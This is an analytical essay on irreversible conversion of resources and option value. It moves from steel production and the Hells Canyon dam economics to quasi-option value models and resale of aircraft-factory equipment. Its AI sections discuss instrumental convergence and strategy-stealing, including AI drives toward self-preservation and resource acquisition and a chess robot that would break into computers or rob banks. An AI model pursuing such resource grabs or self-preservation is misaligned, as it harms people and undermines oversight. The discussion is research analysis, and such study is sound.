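# Irreversible conversion of matter and the loss of option value

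## Raw resources, configured resources and why the difference matters

Most raw materials can be made into many different things, but most finished things serve only a few purposes. Turning raw material into a finished thing therefore produces a tool but gives up alternatives, sometimes permanently. Economists call the value of keeping those alternatives open "option value". It matters in AI safety because several researchers expect advanced AI systems to gather resources on a large scale, and some hope that such systems could do this for people who have not yet decided what they want. It is unclear whether such gathering would stay neutral between those people's possible goals once the resources have to be made into machines.

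A tonne of iron ore, for example, could become cast iron or steel, but also red pigment, a ceramic magnet or the heavy aggregate in radiation-shielding concrete. Smelting rules out the uses that need the oxide. According to *#steelFacts* (2026), a booklet from the industry's trade association, worldsteel, the blast-furnace route takes roughly 1,370 kg of ore, 780 kg of coal, 270 kg of limestone and 125 kg of scrap to make 1,000 kg of crude steel. Converting one tonne of ore this way therefore yields about 730 kg of steel and uses up about 570 kg of coal.

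Steel that has not yet been rolled can still become any of the rolling-mill products that worldsteel lists, such as rails, structural shapes, tubes, wires, bars, coils or plates. Once a mill has rolled it into girders, car bodies and pipelines are no longer options. A girder can still go into a warehouse, an office block or any of many bridges. After a fabricator cuts and drills it for a particular bridge span and a crew lifts it into place, it carries traffic across one river at one location.

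This sequence brings gains as well as losses. For most purposes that involve iron, steel is more useful than ore. A material's usefulness can change independently of its range of possible uses. Smelting makes the metal more valuable for many purposes and eliminates its value for a few, whereas the last step, fixing the girder over the river, makes it more valuable for one purpose and less valuable for nearly all others.

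A resource is *goal-neutral* if it is about equally useful whichever goal its owner later chooses from a stated set. Whether a resource is neutral therefore depends on the set. Ore in a stockyard may be neutral between a bridge and a railway, but it is not neutral if the set includes leaving the hillside as it was, because getting the ore meant digging up the hillside. *Conversion* means putting matter or energy into a particular form, such as a machine, a chip or a solar collector. The result is a *configured resource*, which suits some uses more than others. The *reconversion cost* is what an owner must spend and permanently lose to turn a configured resource to another use.

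*Free energy* is energy that can still do work. Conversion preserves matter and the total quantity of energy, but it uses up free energy. When a blast furnace burns coal, all the energy still exists afterwards, but much of it is in lukewarm air that can't drive anything. Free energy is also one of the physical resources that computation requires, along with time, energy and entropy (roughly, disorder), according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025).

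### Three kinds of irreversibility

People call a conversion irreversible for at least three different reasons, and the reasons come apart in practice.

A conversion is physically irreversible to the extent that it uses up free energy. worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026) puts the industry's average energy consumption in 2024 at 20.95 gigajoules per tonne of crude steel. *Iron and steel*, from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), gives about 24.2 gigajoules for the blast-furnace route alone in 2023. At that rate, making steel from one tonne of ore takes nearly 18 gigajoules, or about 4,900 kilowatt-hours. Part of this energy remains stored in the metal, whose oxygen has already been removed. As IRENA explains, an electric arc furnace can melt scrap without any new reduction of ore. The rest of the energy has dispersed as heat that no later invention can recover,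 though a better furnace would have wasted less.

Economic irreversibility depends on price. An owner can always cut up a bridge, but doing so makes sense only if the value of the steel in its next use, minus the reconversion cost, exceeds the value of the bridge where it stands. That condition usually fails while the bridge still carries traffic and often holds at the end of its life. According to American Institute of Steel Construction figures in Metropolis' *A System for Circularity in Steel*, recyclers recover 98 percent of structural steel at that point, though recycling takes energy. The figure is good evidence that steel keeps much of its generality as a material, but little evidence of how reusable a girder is, because remelting undoes the rolling, cutting and drilling. Builders sometimes test girders and reuse them whole, but the new design then has to fit the lengths and sections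 available from the old building.

Converting matter can also destroy information, which energy alone cannot restore. Much of the world's iron ore lies in banded formations whose layers record the chemistry of oceans more than two billion years ago. Crushing that rock takes little energy compared with smelting it and leaves every atom intact, but it destroys the order of the layers. Even with unlimited energy and a perfect assembler, an engineer could not rebuild the original rock without already knowing what it contained. The only remedy is to record the rock before crushing it, and whoever makes the record has to guess which features later readers will care about.

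The distinction matters most when technology improves. Cheap energy and better machines lower reconversion costs, so a conversion that is economically irreversible now may not remain so. They cannot recover a lost record that nobody copied or refill a drained store of free energy, although the energy loss may be trivial if the store is large enough. The argument that advanced AI will be able to undo whatever it builds therefore addresses economic irreversibility, but does little to address the loss of information or free energy.

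Environmental economists have a theory of when to hold off on an irreversible step. It centres on quasi-option value, which is the value of what one expects to learn later if the step has not yet been taken. Writers on AI reached a related problem by asking what a very capable system would do with matter and energy. No single author has joined these two separate literatures into one position, and the link between them is an inference from reading them together.

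### Why most goals are served by more resources

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Two of these are acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Omohundro's later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), illustrates the idea with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it acquires subgoals of getting more of both. Nothing in its chess goal rules out breaking into computers or robbing banks. The robot also has reason to acquire resources early, since it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them.

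The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal across many goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's candidates include self-preservation, better technology and resources. On this account, even an agent with a modest-looking goal can have reason to seek more resources. An agent that cared only about what happens on its home planet could still use distant matter to build computers to plan how to manage the planet, or defences to protect it. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, as long as checking didn't require it to give up anything it valued.

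Bostrom's paper explains that resources are so widely useful because, with mature technology, basic resources such as space, matter and free energy "could be processed to serve almost any goal". This claim is about resources before processing and does not imply that they can serve almost any goal afterwards. It also lists matter and free energy together, although the processing uses up only the free energy. Bostrom does notice that conversion can fail, since agents without the technology to turn generic physical resources into useful infrastructure may not find it worthwhile to gather more of them. But the thesis was not designed to settle what happens to the choices of an agent who has already converted its resources.

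The thesis also has critics. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) models an agent moving through a decision tree, where each option makes a set of probability distributions over final outcomes available. Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals is partly true, but proves that no such measure of power can rank every pair of options. In many situations, an observer must know something about the agent's final goals to say which option gives it more power. The claim predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Tarsney also points out that earlier formal results, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of an agent allocating resources across separate regions, rest on substantial assumptions. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that rational agents with randomly selected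 desires lean towards leaving less to chance and preserving their desires but, by Tarsney's account, Gallow does not think they also lean towards seeking power.

Tarsney's negative result bears directly on configured resources. Two owners of ore are easy to rank by how much each has, but ranking an owner of rails against an owner of pipes requires knowing whether they want to move people or water. Conversion tends to leave owners with resources for which "more" has no clear meaning.

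### Flexible influence

If resources help with most goals, then people who want a good long-run future have an obvious reason to ensure that a large share of the world's resources ends up under human control, even before anyone has decided what to do with them. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this an explicit premise, the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals are not those of the people it affects) could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of *flexible* influence.

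In the standard illustration, humans hold 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds 1%. The humans can split into 99 coalitions, each holding 1%, and each coalition can do whatever the AI does. All hundred parties are in the same position, so each should expect the same result, and the humans should expect to finish with 99%. In practice they might do better, for instance by cooperating to shut the AI down.

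The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor had worked out the mathematics behind this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In Taylor's setting, *n* players each choose an action, and the actions together with some unknown fact about the world, *X*, determine how the players divide a total of one. The game is symmetric, so a player's share depends on what the players do and not on who they are. Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for a whole number *k* greater than 1, can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the expected shares whatever *X* turns out to be, if it knows the other side's policy. With *k* = 100, the proof is the 99% argument. The majority divides into 99 groups of the minority's size, and each group draws its actions independently from the minority's probability distribution. By symmetry, all 100 groups then have the same expected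 share, so the majority expects 99% of the total.

The guarantee changes in steps, so a coalition just short of two-thirds is guaranteed only one half. A reader replied to the post that some games really do limit such a coalition to one half. Taylor also raised a more practical difficulty. How to gain resources depends on a party's circumstances, so copying another party means adapting its policy to one's own, and it is not obvious how.

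In this theorem, the worth of a share does not depend on what its holder wants. Christiano's version relies on the word "flexible" to secure the same property. An unaligned AI may know exactly what it wants, but humans, on Christiano's account, do not yet know what they want in the long run and may need a long time to work it out. They therefore need influence whose use they can decide later. If the AI turned everything it controlled straight into paperclips, copying it would leave people with paperclips instead of that influence. The copying argument therefore succeeds only to the extent that the AI pursues its goal through means that would be equally useful for human goals.

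Christiano's clearest case is money. Suppose an unaligned AI could grow rich by running some business. An AI working for humans could run the same business in the same way, and the only difference would be that the profits went into a different bank account. Nobody has to settle the purpose of the money in order to earn it. Money is an unusually favourable example, however, because it is a claim on other people's goods and not a physical good itself. The business may own a factory that can make only one product, while its owner stays flexible for as long as somebody else will buy the factory. That way out gets narrower as the sums get larger, and it closes for humanity as a whole, which has no one outside to sell to. (There are other ways for the assumption to fail: Joe Carlsmith, for one, worries that good values may lose out under competition to values that favour growth for its own sake.)

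### When the resource has to be built first

Taylor had already considered a case in which resources are useless until somebody builds them for a particular future. In *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user’s behalf*, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years. No one knows which, and people's beliefs about it can't be reconciled. Each solar panel absorbs either green or blue light. It makes no sense to ask how much power a person has overall in this world, because they have at least two separate amounts, one if the sun turns green and another if it turns blue. Taylor sums this up by saying that convergent subgoals "aren't totally convergent".

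An AI buying panels for a user who has not made up their mind can buy each colour in the same proportion as the market as a whole. If 60% of the panels that everyone buys are green-absorbing, it puts 60% of the user's budget into green panels and 40% into blue. A user with 1% of the total budget then owns 1% of the panels of each colour, and will generate 1% of the energy under either sun. The user would do better with a firm and correct belief, but matching the market keeps their share from falling. Taylor extends the method to discount rates (how much less a later benefit counts than an earlier one) and to preferences about which parts of the universe to colonise. The AI doesn't need good beliefs about these questions if it can estimate what its competitors are betting on and match them.

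The hedge protects the user's relative position, which may be enough in a contest over shares, but it does not protect the resources themselves. If the sun turns green, the 40% of the money spent on blue panels is wasted, for the user and for everyone else. A buyer who could wait ten years for the answer, and do without the energy in the meantime, would put the entire budget into panels that work. Environmental economists would readily recognise this difference, but a calculation of relative power does not capture it.

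The problem is harder when the uncertainty is about goals rather than the sun. The 60/40 split is a reasonable guide because the other buyers are divided over a future they will all share. A rival AI with one settled goal gives no such guide. If it wants a railway, it will turn all its ore into rails, and its purchases won't show what mixture would suit people who might later want bridges, pipes or an untouched hillside. Those people could match it tonne for tonne and hold 99% of the world's rails. Their flexible influence would then depend on how hard it is to turn rails into something else, and on how much ore they could have left in the ground without falling behind while the rival was building. Neither quantity can be derived from the strategy-stealing assumption or Taylor's theorem.

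## A dam in a wild valley: the theory of quasi-option value

In the early 1970s, environmental economists worked out the value of delaying an irreversible step. Much of their theory grew out of a dispute over a single stretch of river.

The Snake River runs between Idaho and Oregon through Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America. The canyon is narrow and steep and carries a lot of water, so it suits both hydroelectric dams and white-water boating. The Idaho Power Company got a licence for three dams there in August 1955 and finished the first, Brownlee, in 1958, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. Other developers proposed dams downstream, including the High Mountain Sheep Dam, which would have created a reservoir more than 50 miles long.

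In 1964 the Federal Power Commission licensed a private consortium to build the dam. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on June 5, 1967 (ELR, *Udall v. Federal Power Comm'n*, 1967). The Commission had considered who should build the dam, and the Court told it to consider also whether the dam should be built at all and whether it would be better to delay construction. John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, then gave evidence at the reopened hearings.

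### What the canyon had to be worth

Krutilla could not put a price on everything the canyon offered. In *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) therefore calculated how much preservation would have to be worth in its first year to match the dam over the long run. They then checked whether the canyon was already worth that much.

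The dam's yearly benefit was the money it would save compared with the cheapest other way of generating the same electricity. That saving would shrink because the dam's technology would stay the same while rival power stations improved. The cost of thermal power had been falling by about 4.5 percent a year for two decades. Allowing for further progress reduced the dam's gross benefits by only 5 to 10 percent but its net benefits by about half, because the dam had only a slight cost advantage. With progress at 4 percent a year and a discount rate of 9 percent, the dam's present value (what all its future net benefits are worth today) was $13,809,000.

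The benefits of preservation would grow instead. Electricity from coal can replace electricity from a dam, but nobody can make a second Hells Canyon. Krutilla and Cicchetti assumed that the number of visits people wanted to make would at first rise by 10 percent a year, and that the amount they would pay per visit would rise by 5 percent. They also assumed the canyon would reach its capacity for visitors after 20 years and growth in demand would slow to the rate of population growth after 50. On these assumptions, a benefit of $1 in the first year would grow into a stream of benefits with a present value of $172.35. Dividing the dam's $13,809,000 by that figure gives $80,122, the first-year benefit at which preservation would be worth as much as the dam.

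The canyon's existing uses were worth an estimated $895,000 a year, about eleven times as much. Fishing accounted for $420,000 of this, at $5 for each of 84,000 visitor days, and hunting for the rest. A conventional appraisal would have favoured the dam, because it would have compared the $895,000 with the dam's average annual benefit of $2.9 million, calculated without allowing for technological progress.

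Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, tested how far the result depended on the assumptions. Across 27 combinations of discount rate and growth in demand, the first-year benefit needed to justify preservation ranged from $39,674 to $147,422. Even the highest figure was about a sixth of the estimated $895,000. But all 27 combinations assumed fairly fast growth. If the canyon's benefits had stayed at $895,000 a year for ever, they would have been worth just under $10 million at a 9 percent discount rate, and building the dam would have been the better choice. Steady growth of roughly 2.5 percent a year would have been enough to favour preservation again. The case for preservation therefore depended on some growth in demand, but much less than the economists assumed. The prices per visitor day are a weaker point, because the economists inferred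 them from what people paid for private fishing and hunting rights and did not measure demand in the canyon itself.

None of this included quasi-option value. Krutilla and Cicchetti listed the option value of the canyon's rare geology and wildlife among the losses they had not evaluated. Their case rested on trends they thought they could predict. In the model that Fisher and colleagues built, a planner can add development but never remove it. The planner should therefore sometimes reject a project that would pay today if they would soon want to undo it. Because the dam's benefits were falling and the canyon's were rising, the model implied that the dam should be built immediately or not at all. If those trends were certain, the planner had nothing to learn by waiting.

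But Fisher and colleagues noted that a later planner could revisit a decision not to build if, for instance, the long decline in energy costs reversed. That reversal came a year later, with the oil crisis of 1973. By April 1975 the Federal Power Commission was reporting a power shortage in the Pacific Northwest and asking Congress to leave it free to license the dam. Because the canyon had not been flooded, Congress could still take the shortage into account.

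Congress protected the river anyway, with a bill that created a recreation area of about 662,000 acres, barred the Commission from licensing new dams there and protected 68 miles of the Snake. In *S. 322* (1975), a memorandum named after the bill, White House adviser James Cannon recommended that President Ford sign it, and Ford did. According to the attached papers, the original hydroelectric scheme would have produced as much energy each year as 18 million barrels of oil, and a scaled-down version as much as 11 million. The power industry estimated that a coal-fired plant to replace the smaller scheme would have needed about $500 million more in capital.

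The Department of the Army did not object to the bill, but thought Congress would make a more informed decision once studies of the region's water were complete. This argument about the value of learning would have had more force against a dam than against a law protecting the river, because a later Congress can repeal a law.

*The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) explains that a reservoir changes the ground beneath and around it. Sediment settles in the still water, and waterlogged banks slide when the level drops, as they did at Brownlee. If engineers later removed the dam, a different landscape would emerge, and different plants and animals would colonise it. A firm that builds too large a factory also makes an irreversible mistake, since it can't get its money back, but society can build another factory. Fisher and Krutilla compare losing a species to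 losing all the information needed to make a machine that people might want again.

They add that the cost of restoration depends on what people want restored. A replanted valley may satisfy someone who wants a pleasant campsite, but someone who values an undisturbed ecosystem may see it much as a collector sees a forged painting. The reconversion cost of a dammed valley is therefore moderate for some later goals and infinite for others.

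### The two-period model

*Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) added the prospect of learning, which the Hells Canyon calculation had left out. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year and named the result the *irreversibility effect*: when a commitment can't be undone, the prospect of learning favours committing less now. The simplest version of the model is in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997).

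A planner controls a tract of land for two periods. In the first, the planner either develops it (*d*₁ = 1) or leaves it alone (*d*₁ = 0). The planner gets the same choice in the second period (*d*₂) only if the land is still undeveloped. The net benefit in the first period, *B*₁(*d*₁), is known. The benefit in the second period is *B*₂(*d*₁ + *d*₂, θ), where θ stands for whatever the planner doesn't yet know, such as whether a plant in the valley will yield a medicine. The planner learns θ at the start of the second period, before choosing *d*₂.

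Writing E for an average weighted by probability, the expected value of developing now is

V̂(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

A planner who waits will see θ and then take whichever option is better, so waiting has an expected value of

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

Now take a planner who ignores the prospect of learning and replaces each uncertain benefit with its average. This was ordinary practice in cost-benefit analysis, and Fisher admits to having done it. The value of waiting then appears to be

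V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The value of developing now is the same for both planners, because after development the news comes too late to act on. They disagree only about waiting, and the size of the disagreement is the quasi-option value:

V̂(0) − V∗(0) = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]} ≥ 0.

Fisher derives the inequality from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function (one whose graph never bends downwards) is at least as large as the function's value at the average. This applies because taking the larger of two numbers is a convex function. More directly, whatever θ turns out to be, the better of the two options is at least as good as the one that looked better on average, so choosing after the news can't do worse on average than choosing before it. The two averages are equal only if the news could never make the planner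 regret the earlier choice.

This derivation holds even if the benefits are in money and the planner is indifferent to risk, caring only about the average amount. An older concept, also called option value, does depend on risk aversion, and economists now agree that it can be positive or negative. Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to distinguish the two, although later writers, including Fisher, often dropped it. Even someone who would happily stake a fortune on a fair coin toss should count quasi-option value as a reason to wait, because it comes from being able to change a decision.

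Irreversibility is essential, though. If the planner could undo development at no cost, the news would be just as useful after developing as after waiting. Learning would then add the same value to both options, so it could not change the decision.

### An example with numbers

Suppose developing a valley pays 5 now and 20 later. Preserving it pays nothing now and either 0 or 36 later, with equal probability. A planner who waits can still develop the valley later and collect the 20.

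| Plan | Total if preservation proves worthless | Total if preservation proves worth 36 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Wait, then develop whatever the news | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Never develop | 0 | 36 | 18 |
| Wait, then choose after the news | 20 | 36 | 28 |

A planner who ignores learning considers only the first three rows. Developing now is worth 25, while waiting is worth at most 20, from developing at the end of the period, so this planner builds now. A planner who expects to learn also considers the last row, where waiting is worth 28, and so waits. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of waiting, 28 − 20 = 8. All of it comes from the half of cases in which the news is good for preservation and the planner gets 36 instead of 20.

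The valley is worth keeping for now even though preservation has the lower expected value, 18 against 20. The prospect of learning more can justify keeping something that will probably turn out not to be needed.

In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) worked through a partly realistic case. Botanists had found a perennial wild relative of maize in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. If breeders could produce a perennial crop from it, farmers would no longer have to replant every year. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a one-in-four chance that preserving the habitat would bring any benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion. They gave development a 90 percent chance of bringing some benefit, with a maximum of $7 billion. The expected future benefits were $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development, yet the quasi-option value was $0.328 billion. A planner should have cleared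 the land only if the immediate benefits of clearing it exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. The example shows that quasi-option value can remain even when there is a large gap in expected benefits, although the figure does not estimate the habitat's actual worth because the probabilities were invented.

### Quasi-option value and postponement value

Economists arrived at a similar idea by studying business investment. In their 1994 book on investment under uncertainty, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck consider a firm deciding when to build a factory whose cost it can never recover. Next year the price of the factory's product will either rise or fall. The firm may do better to wait a year, and give up a year's revenue, than to invest just before the price falls. Dixit and Pindyck measure how much the firm gains from being able to delay the decision, compared with having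 to make it now. This gain is called *postponement value*.

Postponement value and quasi-option value differ in the valley example, although Fisher claimed that they are equivalent. A planner who must decide now will develop and get 25, while one who may delay will wait and get 28. Being allowed to delay is therefore worth 3, which is the postponement value, while the quasi-option value is 8.

The mistake is in one step of Fisher's proof. Fisher writes postponement value as the best the planner can do with learning minus the best the planner can do without it. In the example, the first is the larger of 25 and 28, and the second is the larger of 25 and 20. Fisher then cancels the first-period benefits, treating them as identical in both expressions, but they cancel only if the planner makes the same first-period choice in both. Here the planner waits with learning and develops without it,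 so the 5 from developing early is left over.

Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent*, corrected the claim by splitting postponement value into quasi-option value and what they call pure postponement value, which is what delay would gain or lose if nobody learned anything. In the example, delay without learning reduces 25 to 20, so the pure postponement value is −5. Adding the quasi-option value of 8 gives a postponement value of 3.

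Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) responded to an earlier version of that criticism in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* and showed that part of Fisher's claim holds. The two values coincide if the planner would have waited even without learning. Suppose that early development loses 5 instead of gaining 5. Developing now is then worth 15, waiting without learning is worth 20, and waiting with learning is worth 28. Both of Fisher's expressions give 8. This result still depends on what "having to decide now" means. If the only alternative to building today is never to build, that alternative is worth 18 rather than 20, and the freedom to delay is worth 10. Fisher's equivalence is therefore a special case. It fails when a planner who ignored learning would build at once, whether or not learning changes that decision, unless the news is worthless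 and both values are zero.

If the law already protects the valley for the first period, a study that will reveal the valley's value is worth up to 8. If the planner would otherwise start building tomorrow, the same study is worth only 3, because commissioning it means giving up the early income.

A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. If early development paid 12 instead of 5, building now would be worth 32 and waiting 28. The planner should then build now, even though the quasi-option value would still be 8. Postponement value would be zero because the planner would not use the freedom to delay.

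Analysts can also make the opposite error, which Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, helps to identify. They commonly compare building now with never building. Suppose early development pays 7, so that building now is worth 27, or 9 more than never building, which is worth 18. An analyst who subtracted the quasi-option value of 8 would still find 1 in favour of building. But waiting is worth 28, so building now is a mistake. The analyst has forgotten that a planner who waits can build later even without any news. Waiting without news is therefore worth 20, which is 2 more than never building. Traeger calls this difference the simple option value and proves that a planner should build now only if the project's advantage over never building exceeds the sum of the two option values.

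### Developing part of the valley

So far the planner has had to develop all of the valley or none of it. Fisher and Hanemann proved their result only for that choice, assuming that benefits rise in proportion to the area developed. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) cautions that some of the conclusions need modifying when the planner can choose an intermediate level of development.

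Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, uses a model with two periods and perfect information in the second, where each extra hectare adds less value than the one before, whether the planner develops it or preserves it. A planner who expects to learn never develops more in the first period than one who does not, and develops strictly less if there is some chance of news that would make them want part of the land back. The irreversibility effect still holds, but it is now a reason to develop less rather than to develop nothing.

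With partial development, quasi-option value also splits into the total gain from learning and the charge per hectare that would lead a planner who ignores learning to develop the right amount. Graham-Tomasi calls this charge the quasi-option tax. It equals the expected second-period loss from being unable to reverse the last hectare developed. In the all-or-nothing valley, the tax is half of 36 − 20, or 8, the same as the quasi-option value. With diminishing returns, the two differ. There may be little chance that news would make the planner want the first few hectares back, so the tax on them is close to zero. The tax rises as development reaches land the planner is more likely to want back. Hanemann had concluded that the concept was not well defined in this case. Graham-Tomasi answered that there are two well-defined concepts, which are equal when benefits are linear.

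This result is more useful than the original one to anyone holding a stock of raw material. It implies that they can convert some of it without limiting their later choices much, and that the case for restraint gets stronger as the unconverted stock shrinks.

### When learning favours committing more

The irreversibility effect does not always hold, although it sounds like common sense. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a condition that determines whether it holds in many cases, and Graham-Tomasi's analysis of imperfect information builds on it. The condition concerns the marginal value of today's commitment, which is how much a little more commitment now would add to or subtract from the best result available later. That value depends on what the planner will believe by then, and better information spreads those later beliefs out towards certainty one way or the other. If the marginal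 value is a concave function of belief (one whose graph never bends upwards), this spreading lowers its average and the planner should commit less, whereas if it is convex the planner should commit more. If it is neither, the condition does not determine which way the commitment should change.

The valley satisfies the condition for committing less. Let *p* be the planner's later belief that preservation is worth 36. In the second period, developed land yields 20, while land still wild yields the larger of 20 and 36*p*. The marginal effect of early development on the second period is therefore the smaller of 0 and 20 − 36*p*, which is concave in *p*. At the planner's initial belief of *p* = ½, the effect is 0. With perfect information, *p* becomes either 0 or 1, and the effect is 0 or −16. The average is −8, which again gives the quasi-option tax of 8.

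For a different kind of investment the result reverses, and the prospect of learning increases irreversible spending. Suppose that a road into the valley costs 10, which cannot be recovered, and could later serve either a mine or a hotel, but not both. One of these will earn 16 and the other nothing, with equal chance. A planner who will never learn which is which can expect 8 from the road and should not build it. If the planner will find out before choosing between them, the road will earn 16 and is worth building.

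Neither the road nor the dam can be undone, but the road makes later choices possible while the dam removes them. Irreversibility alone therefore does not determine whether the prospect of learning more favours restraint. If a conversion leaves its owner with more useful alternatives than the raw material did, expecting to learn more can make it more attractive, even if it uses up something irreplaceable. Smelting ore into steel often opens up later choices, as the road does, but cutting and drilling a girder for one particular bridge tends to remove them.

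### When developing is how people learn

The basic model also assumes that the news will arrive whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this assumption very important and defend it for endangered species, arguing that people discover a plant's uses by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. The assumption is less plausible for minerals, whose extent may stay unknown until somebody drills. When Congress closed the Hells Canyon area to mining, the Federal Energy Administration complained that nobody had adequately studied what lay underground.

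A change to the valley example shows the difference. Suppose the planner can learn what preservation is worth only by developing a tenth of the valley, and that benefits are proportional to area. Leaving the whole valley alone provides no information and is worth 20, while developing all of it is worth 25. If the planner develops one tenth, that part is worth 2.5, and the other nine tenths, with the information, are worth 0.9 × 28 = 25.2. The total is 27.7, more than either alternative.

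A small irreversible step is best here because it provides information for a larger choice later. The all-or-nothing model cannot represent this, since a planner who has developed the whole valley has no land left on which to use the information. The argument supports a trial only if the trial is small compared with what remains and no less destructive method would give the same information.

### When waiting is irreversible too

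In the valley, waiting costs some early income but closes off no options. Elsewhere, waiting often does close off options. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) studies pollution, where the irreversible harm comes from failing to act. As nutrients run into a lake, algae multiply and the trout decline. When the pollution stops, the lake does not recover along the same path, because nutrients recycle through the sediment and other fish may have taken the trout's place. If people cut the pollution early enough, the trout may recover after many years. Beyond some point they may never come back, and nobody knows exactly where that point is.

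The correction for learning in favour of acting is then the value of later information if people control the pollution now, minus its value if they don't. In the original valley, information was worthless after development, so the correction could only favour waiting. With irreversibility on both sides, it can favour either choice.

Climate policy is the best-known case. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before the damage is certain. But the equipment for cutting emissions is hard to use for anything else, so there is also a reason to delay buying it until people know they need it. The OECD points out that a policy's costs can be irreversible as well as its benefits, particularly when it requires equipment with only one use.

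Suppose unchecked emissions will do damage of either 30 or 0, with equal chance, and clean equipment costing 12 would prevent all of it if installed now. If society has no prospect of learning which it will be, it should buy the equipment, because 12 is less than the expected damage of 15. If society will soon find out, it could wait and buy only in the bad case, but some of the damage will be unavoidable by then. If the unavoidable damage is 6, waiting costs 12 + 6 half the time, or 9 on average, and society should wait. If it is 15, waiting costs 13.5 on average, and society should buy the equipment now.

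In the version where 6 becomes unavoidable, the prospect of learning increases emissions today, even though they are irreversible, because buying the equipment is irreversible too. If society could resell unwanted equipment for what it paid, acting now would cost only 6 on average and would be better than waiting. Information would then be worth 6 whichever course society took, so the two parts of the correction would cancel out. In practice, used machines seldom sell for their full price, and sales from closed aircraft factories give some idea of how much their owners lose.

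More detailed economic models of climate policy have given similarly mixed results. Charles Kolstad showed in 1996 that the permanence of emissions is a reason for extra caution only if people might later want to bring their emissions below zero. If they only want to emit less than before, they still can. The sunk cost of equipment, by contrast, affects them as soon as they want less equipment than they own. Alistair and David Ulph found that Epstein's condition does not give a definite answer even in a simple model of global warming, and that the prospect of learning can raise today's emissions. Pindyck, too, treated the sunk costs of a policy and the lasting damage it avoids as opposing forces, and which is stronger depends on the values used in the model.

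These results do not show that delay is the right climate policy. In the example, society should act now if it will not learn more later. Even if it will, it should still act now if delay makes enough of the damage unavoidable. A threshold like the one in the lake could make the unavoidable part grow very suddenly. The results do rule out a general presumption in favour of whichever option looks like doing nothing. Leaving a resource alone keeps choices open only if the resource will still be there later. An unmined hillside will be, but a star burns its fuel whether or not anyone has decided how to use the energy.

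## Closed aircraft factories: what configured equipment is worth in another use

Once the valley was developed, nothing the planner learned could be of any use. Most conversions are less final. An owner can usually move a machine to another job, and the cost of a wrong choice depends on how much of the machine's value survives the move. In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) measured that loss of value for equipment from aircraft factories that closed in southern California after the Cold War.

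US defence purchases of aerospace equipment more than tripled between 1977 and 1988, then fell back to their 1977 level by 1995. Ramey and Shapiro obtained confidential sales records from three aircraft and missile plants, each owned by a different company. Over 1,000 buyers paid $18.7 million for more than 20,000 lots, including milling machines, cranes and cafeteria chairs. Second-hand prices can mislead because owners may sell their worst machines and keep the best. That bias should be small here because the plants had run out of orders and the companies were selling all the equipment in them.

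### How much value survived

One plant also supplied the original price and purchase year of 129 lots, covering almost everything it sold for $10,000 or more. Ramey and Shapiro converted each price into the money of the auction year, using a price index for that kind of equipment. They then estimated the loss from age and the loss from everything else together:

K = I × exp[−(δ₁a + δ₂a²)]

S = c + (1 − α − γ)K + e

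Here *I* is the adjusted original cost, *a* is the machine's age, *K* is its replacement cost after depreciation and *S* is the sale price. The discount α depends on the type of equipment, and γ is an extra discount for rebuilt machines. The constant *c* is small, and *e* is the residual. Ageing lowers the price of older machines more than that of newer ones, whereas α lowers the price of every machine of a given type by the same proportion, even one bought the day before the sale. Comparing machines of different ages therefore separates the two losses.

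Separating wear from the rest of the discount matters because a machine wears out whatever its owner does with it. Ramey and Shapiro estimate that age lowers a machine's value by 8.8 percent a year when it is one year old and by 1.5 percent when it is thirty. Their average of 4.9 percent was in line with earlier studies, so the rest of the discount probably doesn't reflect wear. Adjusted for age, the equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost.

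| Type of equipment | Lots | Discount | Share of value left |
|---|---|---|---|
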